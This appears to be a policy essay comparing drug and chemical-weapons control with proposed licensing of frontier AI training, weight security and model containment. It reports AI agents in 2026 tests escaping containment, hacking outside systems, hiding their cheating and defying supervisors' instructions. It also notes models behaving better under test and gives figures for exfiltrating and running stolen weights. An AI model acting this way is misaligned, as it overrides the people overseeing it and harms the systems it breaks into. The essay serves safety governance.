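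The laboratory can close accounts used for distillation, but it cannot retrieve the answers they have already collected. In October 2026 Anthropic described new defences, including a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of that month, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

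Existing law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. Huxiu points out that American prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad, and that a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a rival model its abilities. On 5 August 2026 senators introduced S. 5252, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a House bill on the same subject and calls for sanctions on the laboratories involved. Any such law would have to distinguish forbidden distillation from ordinary distillation, even though a customer's questions can look the same in both.

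### Stolen, leaked and released weights

Weights are the most serious loss because whoever copies them has the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone could also send it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second in just over two hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

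The two best-known leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both models were weak by today's standards, but the LLaMA leak is a warning about research exceptions, because it took only one careless or dishonest licence holder to make the weights public.

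The best-documented thefts from leading laboratories have involved secrets other than model weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and took details of its technology, but the public did not learn of this until July 2024. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022, and Google found out only in late 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding copied files for more than a year before Google noticed, so an insider might also be able to copy model weights undetected.

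*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states in their highest-priority operations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections were meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's fourth level as a target for models that could fully automate AI research.

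One of Anthropic's protections limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy, which would give the security team time to notice the theft. Such a limit seems a sensible condition for any licence. But AI laboratories mostly assess their own security, whereas government inspectors check morphine factories.

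American export law offers little extra protection. The abandoned Biden-era control on model weights would have covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing formally removed it.

Many developers publish their weights deliberately, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. That release set off an intense policy debate in Washington, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Once people have downloaded the file, the developer can delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but it cannot find the other copies or switch them off. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and publish the result under another name. An open release, unlike a theft, is noticed at once, but it still cannot be reversed, so a licensing authority would have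 to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

### Models that exceeded their limits under test

Even a laboratory with honest staff and secure buildings could lose control of its model. OpenAI has disclosed that during its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hansen writes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations.

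OpenAI later paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It explained the pause in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) and said that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

In these incidents, the model's activity crossed the boundary, so records of chips, customers or files would not necessarily have shown it. Even a single run can do harm. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody must first notice a problem, and stopping the model does not repair the systems it has already broken into.

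The July incident happened during a safety evaluation, one of the activities that MIRI's draft would let an international body exempt from the ban. An inspector checking the laboratory, the purpose and the amount of computing would have found nothing wrong with the application. The licence would also need to set containment conditions and give someone outside the research team the power to stop the test.

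## What the drug cases and the AI proposals share, and where they differ

The drug system and the main AI proposals share most of their parts. The table compares parts of the Single Convention with their nearest counterparts in MIRI's draft treaty, the MAGIC plan for one international laboratory, ControlAI's licensing brief and the Sanders bill.

| Part | Drugs | Nearest AI counterpart | What AI lacks |
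|---|---|---|---|
| What is classified | Named substances | Training runs above a FLOP threshold (MIRI); systems with listed traits (Sanders) | A fixed thing to list, since further training changes a model |
| Who classifies | WHO advises and the CND votes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes (MIRI); a new federal department (Sanders) | Scientists who can block a listing, as WHO can |
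| Permitted purpose | Medicine and science | Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe (MIRI) | An agreed way to judge what is safe |
| Ceiling | Each country's yearly estimate of need | A cap on each training run and a possible cap on world chip production (MIRI) | Any estimate of need |
| Licence holder | Manufacturers and traders | Developers and data centres (ControlAI); one laboratory (MAGIC) | Nothing |
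| Tracing | Records, import certificates and trade returns | Chip registers and inspectors at declared sites (MIRI) | A way to trace copied weights |
| Response to a breach | A deduction from next year's supply, a stop on exports, then an embargo | A pause, trade restrictions and in extreme cases force (MIRI); prison (Sanders) | A way to take back a leaked model |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Sanders and Casar would give their new department a board of independent AI experts, but the board could only advise. Congress could let it block a classification that the evidence does not support. The missing estimate of need would be much harder to supply.

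### Nobody can estimate a country's need for AI

A health ministry can work out how much morphine it needs from the number of patients. If 10,000 people a year die in severe pain, and each needs 60 milligrams a day for 90 days, the country needs 54 kilograms:

*10,000 × 60 mg × 90 = 54,000,000 mg = 54 kg*

The ministry may miscount its patients, and the American oxycodone quotas show how inaccurate an estimate can become when officials infer need from sales. But the actual need for morphine has a natural limit, because a patient whose pain is under control has no use for more.

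Medical need limits a country's demand for morphine, but demand for advanced AI has no such limit. A better model is useful in almost any job, and a government's idea of what it needs depends on what its rivals have. If one country declared a need for 10²⁶ FLOP a year and its neighbour declared ten times as much, the first would probably raise its figure. Morphine estimates don't escalate like this, because one country's purchases don't increase another's medical need.

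An authority could still estimate what a single project needs. A researcher who wants to train 20 models of 10²³ FLOP each needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a reviewer can ask whether ten models would answer the research question. This could work for a research exception, where applicants have to describe their experiments, but it would not work for a commercial developer, who can always find customers for a better model.

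The alternative is a fixed cap set without regard to need. Keep the Future Human combines a hard cap on the computation used to train a model with a limit on how fast the finished model may run. Officials could enforce both without knowing how much demand there is for AI.

### Drugs are used up, but weights can be copied

A thief can sell a stolen kilogram of morphine only once. When the buyers have used it, the thief has to steal more, which gives the police another chance to notice. Limiting the quantity of morphine helps because it leaves less in the warehouses to steal. But someone who steals model weights has a permanent supply and can give copies to anyone else.

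Model weights are therefore more like a recipe than a drug, and drug control has had little success controlling recipes. Governments could not stop chemists from knowing how to turn P2P into methamphetamine, so they tried to restrict the ingredients.

The best reply is that a stolen model needs an ingredient too, because nobody can run it without chips. But it may not need many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on 13 of them:

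*1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5*

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, with a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, outside monitored sites. They chose the memory limit to prevent secret training across many small clusters, but it would not stop a thief from running a stolen model on an unmonitored cluster. The thief would keep the model, but chip controls would still limit the scale of misuse because 16 chips could not serve millions of users.

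### A morphine factory is safe to run

Drug inspectors visit a morphine factory mainly to prevent theft, because making the drug poses little danger to the public. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about medicines that fail in trials, which the company shelves with little risk that anyone will seize and use them. An unreleased AI model is worth stealing, and it can also do harm during development.

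More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They were looking for answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. This happened in testing, not training, but the two can be hard to separate because developers often train a model by having it attempt tasks like these.

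States do license other work that is dangerous in itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a permit to build a reactor, a separate licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest keeping systems off outside networks and preventing model weights from being taken out.

This answers the objection for systems whose likely accidents engineers understand, such as nuclear reactors, where they can calculate how a core overheats. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a model more capable than any before it, so a licence to train one would rest on much weaker evidence.

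### Approval without knowing what to test for

WHO's experts can study a drug before they recommend a schedule for it, but an AI authority that wanted to test a model before ruling on it would have to let someone train it first. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly.

Carpenter and Ezell, who examine this problem most closely, compare AI with the FDA's approval of medicines rather than with drug scheduling, but a licensed exception would need the same kind of evidence. The FDA's system works partly because the regulator knows what it is approving. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so doctors can pool what they learn about it. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The safety record of one version may therefore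 reveal little about another.

The FDA also knows what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and statisticians can estimate how often a given drug will damage it. With AI, people can imagine some harms but can't estimate their probability, and other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, tend to try the attacks they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

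Even when regulators know which tests they want, they may struggle to get them. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. AI developers also face far less oversight than banks, for which American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

Defenders of a drug-style system can reply that governments also control some drugs before anyone has tested them properly. The CND can impose provisional control, and China schedules nitazenes as a class. An AI authority could likewise presume that any general model larger than those already tested is dangerous. That presumption would justify a ban, but it would not help a developer show that a particular model deserves an exception.

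Carpenter and Ezell think regulators might learn to do this over time. In 1906, American drug law gave officials no veto over most medicines. It began requiring a review before sale in the 1930s, and did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. European standards were weaker but gradually moved towards the American ones, so competition between countries need not lower standards.

The American drug reforms followed crises, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. Regulators can therefore learn by trial and error with narrow medical models, where mistakes are survivable, but doing so with much more capable general models would be reckless.

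### Schedules change slowly

OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), from the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, records that states first amended the treaty's list of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it came into force. The CND is much faster, but WHO's advice on two nitazenes still took 200 days to become binding on the United States. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by about 45% in 200 days:

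*1 − 3^(−200/365) ≈ 0.45*

A FLOP threshold would therefore lose almost half its effectiveness while the paperwork was being processed. Mark and Scher warn, for much the same reason, that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI regulation.

A treaty could deal with some of this by setting changes to the threshold in advance. If the threshold fell every year unless members voted to keep it, a deadlock would tighten the rules. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock would loosen them, because emergency cuts lapse unless the United States and China both approve.

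Regulators could also target large developers instead of particular models or uses, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) article recommends for frontier AI. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A company remains easy to identify when it replaces its model, so officials would not need to define each new product. The approach works less well against a small group that uses better methods to catch up with last year's frontier, so a ban would also need training thresholds.

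### Far fewer producers

Chips would give an AI authority its main advantage over the drug system, because a small group can make methamphetamine in a kitchen but could not make an H100 chip. Scher guesses that about three factories make the chips' key component, whereas India alone licensed tens of thousands of opium farmers.

This advantage is greatest for chips that haven't been sold yet. Older chips are already spread around the world, and smugglers have taken several hundred thousand to China. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Accounting for 99% of the world's morphine could satisfy a drug official, but if an AI authority accounted for 99% of ten million H100s, 100,000 would still be missing. Running at half capacity, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban, in under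 six hours, and 10²⁷ in about eight months.

### How much leakage each system can survive

The harm from diverted drugs is roughly proportional to the amount diverted. Halving diversion prevents about half the harm, so imperfect controls are still worth having. India kept supplying the world's drug companies even though its government estimated that it was losing at least 5% of its opium crop to diversion.

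If a model is dangerous enough, a single escape could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons.

As an illustration, suppose that each licensed site has a 1% chance a year of letting such a model escape, and that the sites fail independently. The chance that ten sites all get through ten years without an escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

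*Ten sites: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

*One site: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%*

The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Sites | Yearly chance of an escape at each | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% |
| 24 | 1% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |

Making each of ten sites ten times safer has about the same effect as closing nine of them. Each of the ten would need a yearly risk of about one in 10,000 to keep the combined ten-year risk at 1%, and nobody has enough experience guarding such models to show that a site meets that standard.

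The 1% is invented, and the other assumptions are also doubtful. A single flaw could compromise all the sites that use the same software. Escapes would then tend to cluster, making any escape in a given decade less likely but several at once more likely. The yearly risk would also change as attackers and defenders got better tools.

A single site would be safer than ten unless it were nearly ten times as likely to leak as an ordinary one. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.6%. The single site might be riskier than an ordinary one because every foreign spy would target it. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

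The calculation also leaves out the secret sites that a strict limit on lawful ones might encourage, and the mistakes that rival laboratories might catch in each other's work. It assumes that every escape is a disaster, which is false for current models. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 without causing one. The case for a single site therefore applies only to models so dangerous that one copy in the wrong hands would be intolerable.

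### The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines a ban with a small fixed allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it with the nuclear treaty as one of the strongest precedents for binding AI controls. The convention has its own schedules, separate from the UN and US drug schedules. According to UK government inspection guidance (2016), its Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use.

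States may still make and hold these chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, which includes testing gas masks. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the limits:

- A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.
- It must normally make them at a single small-scale facility, in vessels of no more than 100 litres each. The vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total.
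- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes need not declare it.

The one-tonne limit is the same for Malta as for China, so nobody has to estimate either country's need. The limit on vessels makes it hard to exceed the tonne quickly, much as the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips is meant to slow illegal training. The exemption for laboratories means a chemist who needs a few grams does not have to wait for an international inspection.

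The chemical is traced more strictly than morphine. Both governments must notify the inspectorate 30 days before a transfer, and the receiving state may not pass the chemical on to a third state. A state must describe a new facility 180 days before it opens, and then accept inspections and monitoring instruments there. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspectorate can send inspectors to any member state, whereas the INCB needs a government's permission to visit.

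Compliance is good but not perfect. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that declared planned work at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, three of them after the deadline. Late declarations are a minor fault, but Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member, and the other members responded by suspending some of its rights.

The fixed limit would transfer well to AI because it doesn't depend on an estimate of need, which nobody can make. The rule of one main facility per country would not transfer to the most dangerous models. If 24 countries each ran a site with a 1% yearly risk of an escape, the chance of at least one escape within ten years would be 91%. Twenty-four chemical facilities are tolerable because the loss from a theft is limited to the amount stolen.

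For such models, the limit would have to be one site for the whole world, as in the MAGIC plan. Governments would find this harder to accept than the chemical weapons rules, which let each state keep its own facility and watch its own scientists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is no better than the drug treaties at keeping its list current. According to the *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 if its structure and properties resemble those of a listed chemical, or if it could be turned into one in a single final step. These tests resemble the drug treaties' similarity and convertibility tests. They are broad enough to cover new weapons, but states still have to agree to apply them.

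### An illustrative four-tier scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing proposal. Its FLOP figures are placeholders from MIRI's draft, and it bans superintelligence in every tier.

| Tier | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1: open | Training below 10²² FLOP; running models already released | No licence |
| 2: national licence | Training or retraining from 10²² FLOP up to the Tier 3 limits | A decision within 30 days, with written reasons for a refusal |
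| 3: international exception | Narrow systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; retraining existing general models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Approval for a named project, site and amount of computing, with containment rules |
| 4: closed | New general models above 10²⁴ FLOP; any new model with listed abilities, such as escaping containment | Nobody may train one on purpose; one international site may study any that appear |

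A hospital group that trained a model to read scans with 5 × 10²² FLOP would be in Tier 2, and its own government would have to answer within a month. A laboratory that wanted to retrain an existing general model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, to test whether the model could learn to hide a fault, would be in Tier 3. Each rule in the next table is a response to a failure in drug control.

| Rule | Drug-control failure it answers |
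|---|---|
| Thresholds fall by two-thirds each year unless members vote to keep them | Chemists sold new nitazenes while WHO and the CND were still listing earlier ones |
| A retrained or distilled model stays in its parent's tier until tests justify a lower one | Factories in the 1920s avoided certificates by slightly altering morphine |
| Officials base a project's computing allowance on its planned experiments, never on last year's use | American oxycodone quotas followed sales |
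| In Tiers 3 and 4, weights stay on the site and researchers work there | Indian farmers kept back opium gum that they could easily sell |
| Chipmakers and cloud companies report suspicious orders to one database and hold them until someone checks | A distributor kept supplying Kermit, and the DEA could not find most suspicious-order reports |
| Inspectors have no ties to the site, and they test chips as well as counting them | Indian headmen certified the harvests of relatives and neighbours |
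| State and military laboratories need the same licences as companies | State drug factories need no licence, and the INCB has almost no oversight of special stocks |
| The authority can stop work at once, and a court reviews the order afterwards | DEA suspension orders fell from 59 to five in four years |
| The authority publishes its waiting times and surveys laboratories that did not apply | Patients went without morphine, and researchers waited years for cannabis |

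Some of these rules already have an AI version. ControlAI, for instance, would make data centres track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

The falling thresholds are the most burdensome rule. After four yearly cuts, the Tier 2 threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can reach in three days at half capacity. Members would then have to license hobbyists or vote to stop the cuts. They therefore have a few years to find something better than a FLOP threshold.

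MIRI would slow the problem by restricting research into better training methods. The scheme leaves this out, partly because it might fail in American courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would probably allow the government to license the release of models. But courts would presume a ban on publishing research to be unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Drug control has mostly avoided this legal problem because it restricts substances rather than scientific papers.

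The containment rules in Tier 3 and the single site in Tier 4 borrow from nuclear licensing and the MAGIC plan. They do not respond to any failure in drug control, since a drug that leaks from legal supply cannot copy itself. Tier 4 is the hardest to enforce, because a developer may discover only after training a model that it belongs there.

For example, a company with a Tier 3 exception might train a model to design medicines and then find that the model can break out of its test computer. The company should have to stop the model and report the problem immediately, and should face no penalty if it does both. Inspectors could take the weights to the international site, but someone might copy them on the way. They could instead seal the company's computers where they are, but then there would be two sites to guard.
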